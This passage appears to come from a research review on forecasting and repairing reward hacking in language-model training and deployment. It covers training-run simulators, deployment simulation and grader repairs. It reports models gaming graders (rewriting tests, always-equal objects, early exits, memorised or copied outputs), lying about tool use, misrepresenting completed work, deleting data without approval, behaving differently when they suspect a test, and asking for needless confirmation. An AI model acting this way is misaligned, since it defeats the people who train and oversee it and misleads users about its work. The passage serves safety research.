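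Researchers use the recorded attempts from a few real *reference runs* to estimate how strongly the tasks influence one another. They adjust SimHack's parameters until its probabilities fit the behaviour at each step as well as possible. They then fix the parameters, enter a new recipe and simulate the whole run 100 times. The simulated runs differ only in their random draws, and their onsets form the forecast.

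### How accurate is the forecast onset?

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes and more than 19 million attempts. They used two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the policy could write its own run_tests() function. The other 20 had a loophole that rewarded memorization. In those runs, the instructions showed a few example tests and asked for the shortest possible program, and the grader accepted any program that passed those examples, so a policy could store the example answers without solving the problem.

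For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model, all with the same random task order. They then forecast eight recipes for the larger model and compared each forecast with ten real runs of that recipe. As a benchmark, they used five of those ten runs to predict the other five, and repeated this with 100 different splits.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
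| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for errors in the early onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack forecasts onsets better than real runs of the same recipe do because it can average over 100 simulated runs. Onsets vary so much that the median of five real runs is a noisy estimate.

One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has an error of zero in both columns. Hacking probably never reached half of the attempts under this recipe, so every onset, real or simulated, was set to the last step. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

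A developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over needs to know how early it might happen, which the median doesn't show. The last row of the table scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, penalizing forecasts that are too late four times as heavily as those that are too early. On this measure, SimHack was barely better than five real runs on average, and it was worse on three of the eight recipes.

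The accuracy figures apply only to the run_tests() loophole. For the memorization loophole, Deng and colleagues show one forecast beside five real runs but don't report its error.

The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 hours each. Simulating another recipe then takes almost no compute. Building the starting table takes additional compute, which the researchers do not quantify. With 992 tasks, the table requires about a million attempts, roughly 17 times as many as an average run in their dataset. Generating attempts takes less compute than training on them, but SimHack saves the most when a team wants to compare many recipes for one starting policy.

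### Using the forecast to choose a task order

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four task orders. Compared with four ordinary orders, these delayed the real onset of hacking by 96.6 per cent on average, so the policy could train for almost twice as long before hacking took over. It also solved 4.7 per cent more tasks honestly before that point. Over all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79.

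These results do not separate the simulator's contribution from the researchers'. The researchers designed the candidate orders by hand to delay hacking, and they report real runs only for the orders that SimHack rated well. Real runs with the rejected orders would have shown how much SimHack's selection added.

One of the ordinary orders put easy tasks first, as is common practice, and onset came earlier than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard tasks then pile up late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hack. Lyu and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since their policy exploited the judge only on hard problems.

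The fitted simulator can also rank tasks by how strongly a hack on one encourages hacking on other tasks. Among the programs that passed only the visible examples, ordinary mistakes were fairly common and memorized answers much rarer, yet memorization eventually dominated training. The highest-ranked task was about colouring a grid, and a sample program for it returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. Developers could inspect tasks like this before a run, although they would not have found them by counting the most frequent failures.

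### What must developers know beforehand?

Before SimHack can forecast anything, it needs categories of behaviour and a detector that assigns attempts to them. For the run_tests() loophole, the detector compares the model's test function with a hidden set of tests and a reference solution. If the detector missed a different exploit, attempts that used it could be classed as "other", and the update rule ignores the effect of rewarding those attempts. The simulation would then miss the exploit's spread, however well it modelled the known hack.

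SimHack can forecast only for tasks that appeared in the reference runs, so a team that replaces many of its training environments every week would have to keep collecting new reference runs. The published tests include a change of model size, which is encouraging for teams that want to learn from cheap runs, but both models belong to the same family and the larger one is still small.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

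After training, developers need to know what the model will do with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method that OpenAI published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
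3. Search these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind, let an AI judge count the cases, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

In the fifth step, OpenAI compared the frozen rates with those in real conversations once they arrived, much as a Smith predictor compares the measurement with the delayed prediction, yn. The difference shows where the forecast failed. If the AI judge misses the same share of cases before and after release, the comparison is still fair, although both rates are too low. A Smith predictor continuously uses the difference in its next adjustment, whereas OpenAI made one comparison per release and used it to judge and improve the method.

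Real conversations have another advantage over purpose-built tests, which models often recognize and may treat differently. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and 99 to 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests.

### How close were the predicted rates?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of which concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or self-harm. The others include lying about tools and *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The researchers describe calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking, so it is the closest match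 to the exploits that SimHack forecasts.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

For large changes, deployment simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common better than OpenAI's standard test did. The standard test covers nine content categories and uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across those categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the standard test in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no unsafe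 answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the standard test 9 times, both close to chance.

The predicted rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

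For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not beat a forecast that repeated GPT-5.2's rates. It was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes and in only 3 of the 9 with small ones. The table shows six categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
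|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresents completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. It predicted that the exploit would nearly disappear, but the exploit became three times as common.

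The overall comparison depends on a few categories. Without the categories for made-up facts and calculator hacking, the average score would have favoured the simulation. Excluding lying about tools as well would leave almost no difference. A single release with 20 categories is too little evidence to settle which forecast is better. However, the no-change forecast can never predict an increase, which is an obvious weakness.

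### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because users talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release by taking real conversations with GPT-5.4, cutting them off as before and having GPT-5.4 answer again. The users' messages came from the right period, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come mainly from the environment. To measure the effect of changed user traffic, they compared this result with the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2.

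The two errors multiply:

forecast/real = (forecast/repeat) × (repeat/real),

where "repeat" is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own conversations again. They can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the live service, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or file read may no longer return what it did in the original conversation.

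Unlike a Smith predictor, developers can separate disturbances from model errors by rerunning the model on the inputs it actually received, but only after release.

Misbehaviour rates also changed while a model was in service, and in the typical category they changed more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

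### New and rare exploits

The third step, the search for untracked misbehaviour, lets deployment simulation find an exploit that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later established that a search of simulated answers would have revealed it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. It was also common, so the result is little evidence of how well the search would find something subtler.

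The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. This limit follows from the sample size and from an assumption that the search detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the limit would appear about 20 times on average, so it would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new, which is consistent with the prediction but does not exclude rarer failures.

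For behaviours it already tracks, OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one case. The same failure would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Developers could sample more of the conversations in which a failure is likely and correct the estimate for the oversampling. This does not help if the failure depends on a new tool or ability that old conversations did not require.

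OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes such a gap. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A small, closely monitored release like this provides real measurements before most users are exposed, but only after someone has encountered the failure.

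### Can outsiders make the same forecast?

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for private data. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

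*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 hacked its calculator about as often on the old conversations as it had in real use, although the conversations long predate the model. Researchers can therefore reveal an exploit with conversations that contain no trace of it. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks as they were elsewhere. WildChat is mostly short chats and contains little such work.

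Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge recognize deception. Without that reasoning, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

### Forecasts for coding agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task. Developers cannot let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, because it might cause the damage they want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated record in 11.6 per cent of cases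 without these aids and in 49.5 per cent with them, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the same 54,218 tasks from the company's own programmers. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Less serious flags also fell, including those for reward hacking, but Astra searched for credentials more often.

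The simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge mistook the simulated record for the real one in 42.6 per cent of cases. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the forecast would be too optimistic. After excluding tasks in which either model showed such awareness, OpenAI still found 57 per cent fewer serious flags, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The company treats the result as an extra signal about risk inside OpenAI, where the tasks came from, rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users.

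OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also still lists the method among the ways of measuring alignment. Other companies use simulation more modestly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens customer-service agents with simulated conversations before they serve customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and this screening has exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses the results to choose and refine candidates but still bases release decisions on what happens with real customers.

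### What could a developer still change?

| | SimHack | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| When the forecast is ready | Before training | After training, before release |
| What it predicts | When hacking takes over training | How often each misbehaviour occurs in use |
| What it needs | Reference runs on the same tasks and a detector for the hack | Recent conversations, realistic tools and an AI judge |
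| What developers can still change | Task order, learning rate, attempts per task, stopping point | Further training, safeguards, release date |
| Can it reveal an unlisted exploit? | No | Yes, if the exploit is common enough |

SimHack's forecast comes early enough to keep a policy from learning much of a known hack. Its ranking of recipes is the most useful result, because a team can choose the safer of two recipes even if both predicted onsets are somewhat wrong. Using the forecast to choose a stopping point requires more caution, because the forecasts of early onsets were hardly better than those from five real runs. A team that stops at the predicted onset would also stop too late, because half of all attempts are hacks by then. The simulated curves could also predict when hacks reach a lower level, such as 5 per cent of attempts, but Deng and colleagues measured accuracy only at 50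 per cent.

By the time developers can simulate a deployment, the model has already learned whatever training rewarded, but they can still withhold it, train it further or prepare a monitor for the behaviour they expect. The forecast that lying about tools would triple would have been a good reason to take such steps, but the same method would have suggested that calculator hacking was almost solved. Developers can detect a simulated environment that doesn't match real use before the next forecast by repeating the simulation with a model already in use, whose real rates are known. They would then know which categories of forecast they can trust before deciding on a release.

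## What happens when the forecast is wrong or the policy adapts to the repair?

A forecast of reward exploits can be wrong about how common an exploit will be or when it will spread. It can also include an exploit that never appears or omit one that does. Each error has a rough counterpart in a control loop.

| Error in the forecast | Counterpart in a control loop | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong size | Error in the process gain | Too little repair leaves part of the exploit to spread, and too much rejects honest work |
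| Wrong timing | Error in the dead time | A late repair lets the exploit spread, and an early one takes effort away from more urgent problems |
| Wrong exploit | Correction for a disturbance that never arrives | Developers work on a loophole the policy would not have used |
| Missing exploit | Disturbance that the model does not contain | Developers act only after reports arrive, so the full delay returns |

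### Too little repair, or too much

OpenAI forecast that calculator hacking would almost vanish, but it tripled. Developers relying on that forecast would have done too little. Developers also do too little when a repair works less well than they expect. Zarov and colleagues, who made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during their training run, describe such a case.

In one environment, AI agents had to write a compiler for the programming language C. The grader already tested each compiler on altered copies of the example programs, to catch agents that had stored the right outputs for the originals, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the examples and stored the outputs in a table that ignored variable names and spacing. The table gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared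 with 289 for the best honest attempt. Deeper alterations, such as adding redundant brackets, made it fail 98.6 per cent of the time. Zarov and colleagues think the complete fix is to use new programs for every build.

Repairs can also block legitimate work. Fixes in 23 repositories dealt with legitimate programs that a check had rejected or results that the grader had hidden. An undeserved zero does more damage than a lost attempt, because training treats it as a real result and discourages whatever the policy did to get it. Zarov and colleagues therefore recommend that checks during a task raise a flag without changing the grade, and that any block be reversible.

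### Wrong timing and wrong targets

Lyu and colleagues also forecast when exploitation would begin. In their main runs, a pattern with twice the exposure took about half as many steps to reach onset, and they used this relation to predict later runs. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began after only 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted number of steps. All six onsets fell within the 90 per cent range they had recorded beforehand, but a repair timed for a predicted onset at step 100 would have come 27 to 38 steps late.

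An early repair does less harm than a late one. If it closes the loophole completely, it works as well as one that arrives on time. A Smith predictor, by contrast, can become unstable if the dead time in its model is too long or too short. An early repair still takes up reviewers' time, and if it blocks honest work, it does so for longer than an on-time repair would.

Models can start using different exploits at very different points in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge one known bias per training run, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, with four biases for each. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A team that first repaired the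 biases in the other two runs would have wasted its effort, much like a team that blocked only the judge's worst flaw in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

If the forecast misses an exploit, its accuracy on other exploits doesn't help. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training, yet they discovered many kinds of exploit only in the agents' later attempts. In one task, agents had to write a database server in Rust, and one submitted a Rust program that just started a server written in Python. The restrictions that should have prevented this had never taken effect. The team audited new attempts every one to three days, so an unforeseen exploit could earn reward for days before anyone began to repair it.

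### How much must developers remove in advance?

The faster an exploit spreads, the more accurate the forecast has to be. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose an exploit's share of attempts doubles every d training steps, and a repair takes θ steps to have an effect. Whatever the forecast missed then grows by a factor of

2^(θ/d)

before developers can correct it. With θ = 100 and d = 25, the exploit doubles four times, so the factor is 16. An exploit that starts at 1 per cent of attempts reaches 16 per cent.

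If developers act on a forecast and remove 90 per cent of the exploit in advance, they cut it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The remainder then grows sixteenfold to 1.6 per cent, which is 1.6 times the starting level. To end below the starting level, they must remove more than 93.75 per cent.

If they repeat this cycle and remove 90 per cent of the exploit each time, it grows to 1.6, 2.6 and then 4.1 per cent. If they remove 95 per cent, it shrinks to 0.8, 0.64 and then 0.51 per cent. A small difference in forecast quality therefore determines whether the exploit dies out.

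| Doubling time (steps) | Growth in 100 steps | Removal needed to prevent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 times | 50% |
| 50 | 4 times | 75% |
| 25 | 16 times | 93.75% |
| 20 | 32 times | 96.9% |

This threshold matches the limit of e^(-pθ) for controllers of unstable processes. Growth at rate p doubles a quantity every d steps if p = ln 2/d. Substituting this gives

e^(-pθ) = 2^(-θ/d) = 1/16 = 6.25 per cent,

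the same share that developers may leave behind. In both cases, the relative error multiplied by the growth during the dead time must stay below one. The control limit covers errors of either sign at every frequency, while the illustration contains a single error in one direction, so the second is much the simpler case.

A real repair gives some sense of how demanding 93.75 per cent is. The four kinds of hardening that Thaman combined reduced exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, a cut of 87.7 per cent. If the remainder doubled every 25 steps, it would be back at about twice the original level after 100 steps. The same cut would be just enough if the next repair took effect within 75 steps. (This growth is hypothetical, because the models were not in training.)

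Faster repair also lets developers rely less on the forecast. Halving θ from 100 to 50 steps cuts the growth factor from 16 to 4, so developers need to remove only 75 per cent in advance.

### When does exponential growth stop being a fair assumption?

Exponential growth can start only once the policy has tried the exploit. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO tends to make a correct answer even rarer if its probability is well below 1/K, where K is the number of attempts per problem, because training raises the probability of other answers. A rare exploit can become less likely in the same way before it earns any reward.

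Growth also slows once the exploit is common. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives equations for both the early growth and the later slowdown. If a penalty keeps each update close to the current policy, a behaviour's share grows at a rate proportional to that share times the amount by which its advantage exceeds the average. A rare exploit barely affects the average, so its share grows exponentially if its advantage is constant. As the exploit spreads, it raises the average, which reduces the gap between its advantage and the average.

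Without that penalty, the equation for GRPO has an extra factor. For two behaviours with a fixed difference in advantage, an exploit with share x grows at a rate proportional to

x²(1 − x)².

The exploit rate then takes about twice as long to rise from 1 to 2 per cent as from 2 to 4 per cent. A team that measured the doubling time early on would underestimate how fast the exploit would spread. On hard problems, GRPO partly offsets this effect by giving rare successes a larger advantage.

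The experiments do not suggest a single doubling time either. In five of Wang and colleagues' six runs with hacking, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps of onset. In the sixth, it took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, however large the researchers made the bonus. The shortcut in that run was a strict answer format, which the model produced correctly only 66 per cent of the time even when asked for it directly.

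Hacking can decline before it spreads. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models could rewrite the tests that graded their programs. They often tried this during about the first ten steps, but their programs failed the rewritten tests too. They went back to solving the problems, then returned to rewriting tests after about step 25, this time successfully. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. A forecast fitted to the first 20 steps would have predicted that hacking would keep declining.

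The doubling calculation is therefore most useful when the policy has discovered an exploit but still rarely uses it, and the graders don't change during the forecast period.

### A policy that learns what its grader accepts

The illustration also assumes that a repair changes nothing else about the policy. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what a policy learns about a flawed grader and how the policy's behaviour changes when the grader changes. They call the learned ability PRIME, after the paper's title. All three also worked on the Hacker and Auditor.

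A coding model with 14 billion parameters was trained on about 3,200 programming problems. Its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test program with three loopholes. The model could submit an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, end the program before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that interferes with the tests. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, showed whether solutions worked. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests but below 0.1 on the complete ones.

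Throughout training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with submitted solutions. They asked it whether each solution solved the problem, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Human reviewers checked 600 examples and agreed with 92 per cent of these judgements.

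| What the model could do | Training step at which it passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predict whether the flawed tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explain how a wrong solution can pass | 103 |
| Hack in at least 25% of attempts, in two consecutive evaluations | 164 |

The model could therefore predict the grader's verdict more than 100 steps before it hacked often. Its hacking rate levelled off near 65 per cent. In its reasoning about the examples, the model defended 82 per cent of the hacked solutions as correct at step 40, but by step 200 it acknowledged 74 per cent of them as wrong.

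Beigi and colleagues then combined the three answers into a score, the share of hacked examples for which the model earned at least 4 on every question. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before sustained hacking began. To check whether the score added information beyond a simple count of hacks, they compared 200 versions of the model saved before sustained hacking began. The table shows how often these versions hacked 20 steps later.

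| Current hacking rate | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5 to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Versions that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than versions that already hacked often but had a low score, so ranking them by hack count alone would have put them in the wrong order.

The result is promising, but the researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, and the examples covered only loopholes they already knew. The score also does not translate directly into a hacking rate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a slightly higher final score than the main model (0.82 compared with 0.78) but hacked in 48 per cent of attempts, while the main model hacked in 65 per cent. Forty steps of warning would cover less than half of the 100-step delay in the illustration, and over the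 other 60 steps an exploit that doubles every 25 steps would grow about fivefold.

Monitoring the model's written reasoning would have given less warning. About a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when asked directly did not appear in the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

### Blocked exploits and fast rebounds

At about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40 per cent of attempts, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. For three copies, they closed two of the three loopholes. Sixty steps later, each copy relied mainly on the loophole that was still open.

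| Loophole left open | Attempts that used it | Warning from the direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Object equal to any answer | 61% | 12 to 17 steps |
| Configuration file | 54% | 12 to 17 steps |
| Early exit | 49% | 12 to 17 steps |

In each copy, the open loophole accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all hacks. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit rose. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they blocked the leading exploit, but here the model's answers to direct questions also indicated, shortly in advance, which exploit it would use next.

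Another copy received its reward from the complete tests, so hacking no longer increased its reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. Its score on the questions stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

The repair had stopped the behaviour but left the knowledge behind it intact. A forecast based only on the hacking rate would have shown the problem as solved, and one based on the original training run would have predicted a much slower return. An increase from 3 to 25 per cent in 22 steps is a doubling roughly every 7 steps. At that speed, an exploit cut by 90 per cent returns to its old level in only about 24 steps. Developers are unlikely to restore a grader they know is flawed, but a new environment with the same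 flaw could have a similar effect.

Training with random rewards did reduce the score, from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps, although it may also have damaged the model in other ways. Beigi and colleagues also lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points by suppressing the related patterns in the model's internal activity, which supports the claim that the learned knowledge contributes to hacking. But the suppression also produced more ordinary failures, so they do not present it as a ready-made repair.

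All this evidence comes from programming tasks with three planted loopholes, and the experiments with changed rewards used one model. But the same displacement occurred in Zarov and colleagues' much larger run. In one set of programming tasks, agents had found the official solutions in later versions of the code. After the team removed those versions, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from the internet. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

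Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, followed this process for longer. They built simulated versions of rule systems such as airline ticketing and drug patents, and trained a model to score as highly as possible within the rules. Whenever it found a loophole, they added a rule against it, continuing for 100 rounds in five of the systems. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating. Many of the new rules banned the wording of a strategy, and the model kept using the same mechanism in a form that complied. Since the later strategies often scored low, the rules may have made exploitation less rewarding without ending it.

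Stronger penalties did not solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found most of the same ones. The delay can still help if developers use the time to close the loophole.

Training against a detector can also teach a policy to hide its hacks, as experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) show.

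### Can developers refresh the forecast fast enough?

When a process changes, engineers can update the model. *Development of Embedded Speed Control System for DC Servo Motor* (2019) describes a Smith predictor that keeps re-estimating the motor's parameters from new measurements. The design in *Online Delay Estimation and Adaptive Compensation in Wireless Networked System* (2019) estimates a varying network delay. Developers could similarly update a forecast of exploits. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the attacking model reads the grader's new code after every accepted repair and searches for another way around it. This updates only the list of loopholes, not the forecast of which ones the policy will use.

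The illustration gives an estimate of how often developers must refresh. If every round of repair leaves a share r of the exploit, the next round must take effect within

d × log₂(1/r)

steps, or the exploit will be more common than before. With a doubling time of 25 steps and 10 per cent left over, the limit is 83 steps. With a doubling time of 7 steps, as in the rebound, it is about 23. This time has to cover collecting new attempts, updating the forecast, and making and checking the repair.

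New data can improve a forecast. Wang and colleagues measured, during the first 60 steps, whether each shortcut was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. On both sets of tasks, shortcuts more closely associated with success reached onset earlier, and the predicted order was correct for all six exploits. But the earliest onset was at step 68, which would have left eight steps for a repair. The warning before a policy moves to another loophole is also short, at 12 to 17 steps, and developers who asked the questions every 50 steps could easily miss it.

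Zarov and colleagues' audits may have been frequent enough. Towards the end of training, their run produced about 14,000 attempts per step, and each audit covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. If a session was one attempt and each audit included everything since the previous one, audits were at most about seven steps apart. The audits checked for exploits in attempts that had already happened, so running them often shortens the delay but doesn't forecast exploits.

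A broader repair can make refreshing the forecast less urgent. Zarov and colleagues advise developers to enforce the property they want instead of blocking each trick. After the Rust program started a Python server, they began checking during the build that a program contains no outside code and cannot start another program. These checks rule out a class of exploits, including some that nobody has forecast.

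Refreshing the forecast also works less well than refreshing a model of a motor. A new estimate of the motor's parameters does not change the motor, and an adaptive predictor can converge if the true values move slowly enough. A repair based on a new forecast changes what the policy learns next, which can make that forecast outdated. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator keep changing in response to each other.

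### Which control theorems no longer apply?

Most of the theory of the Smith predictor assumes a *linear* process, in which the effects of separate adjustments add up. The experiment with closed loopholes shows how badly that assumption can fail. With all three loopholes open, the hacking rate levelled off near 65 per cent. If closing two loopholes had only removed their share of the hacking, the rates from the three cases, each with a different loophole left open, would have added up to about 65 per cent. They added up to 164 per cent, because each copy of the model switched to the loophole that was still open.

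The theory also assumes that the process keeps the same properties over time. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* lists three conditions: the model is exact, the delay is exact, and swapping the order of the delay and the other parts does not change the result. A repair to a grader does not meet the third condition, because a repair made 100 steps later acts on a policy that has learned something else.

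Without these assumptions, a transfer function no longer describes the process. The closed-loop formula, the delay margin and the small-gain condition in the form Wafi proves for the Smith predictor are then no longer justified. The theorem that every stabilizing controller contains a predictor doesn't carry over either, because its proof assumes a linear process with a fixed delay. The limit of e^(-pθ) is no longer guaranteed and serves only as a rule of thumb for the early growth of an exploit.

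Some predictors for nonlinear processes, including those that use neural operators, come with stability proofs. But these proofs start from known equations for the process, and nobody has such equations for a large language model in training. Deng and colleagues fit a simplified set of equations to recorded runs and test it on new runs instead of proving stability. Developers who wanted to correct graders continuously using such a simulator would have to test the whole loop, including the repairs, because an accurate forecast of an unrepaired run is little evidence that the simulator can predict how a policy behaves after adapting to repairs.

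The limit on unforeseen disturbances still holds, because it depends only on the order of events and not on the equations of the process.
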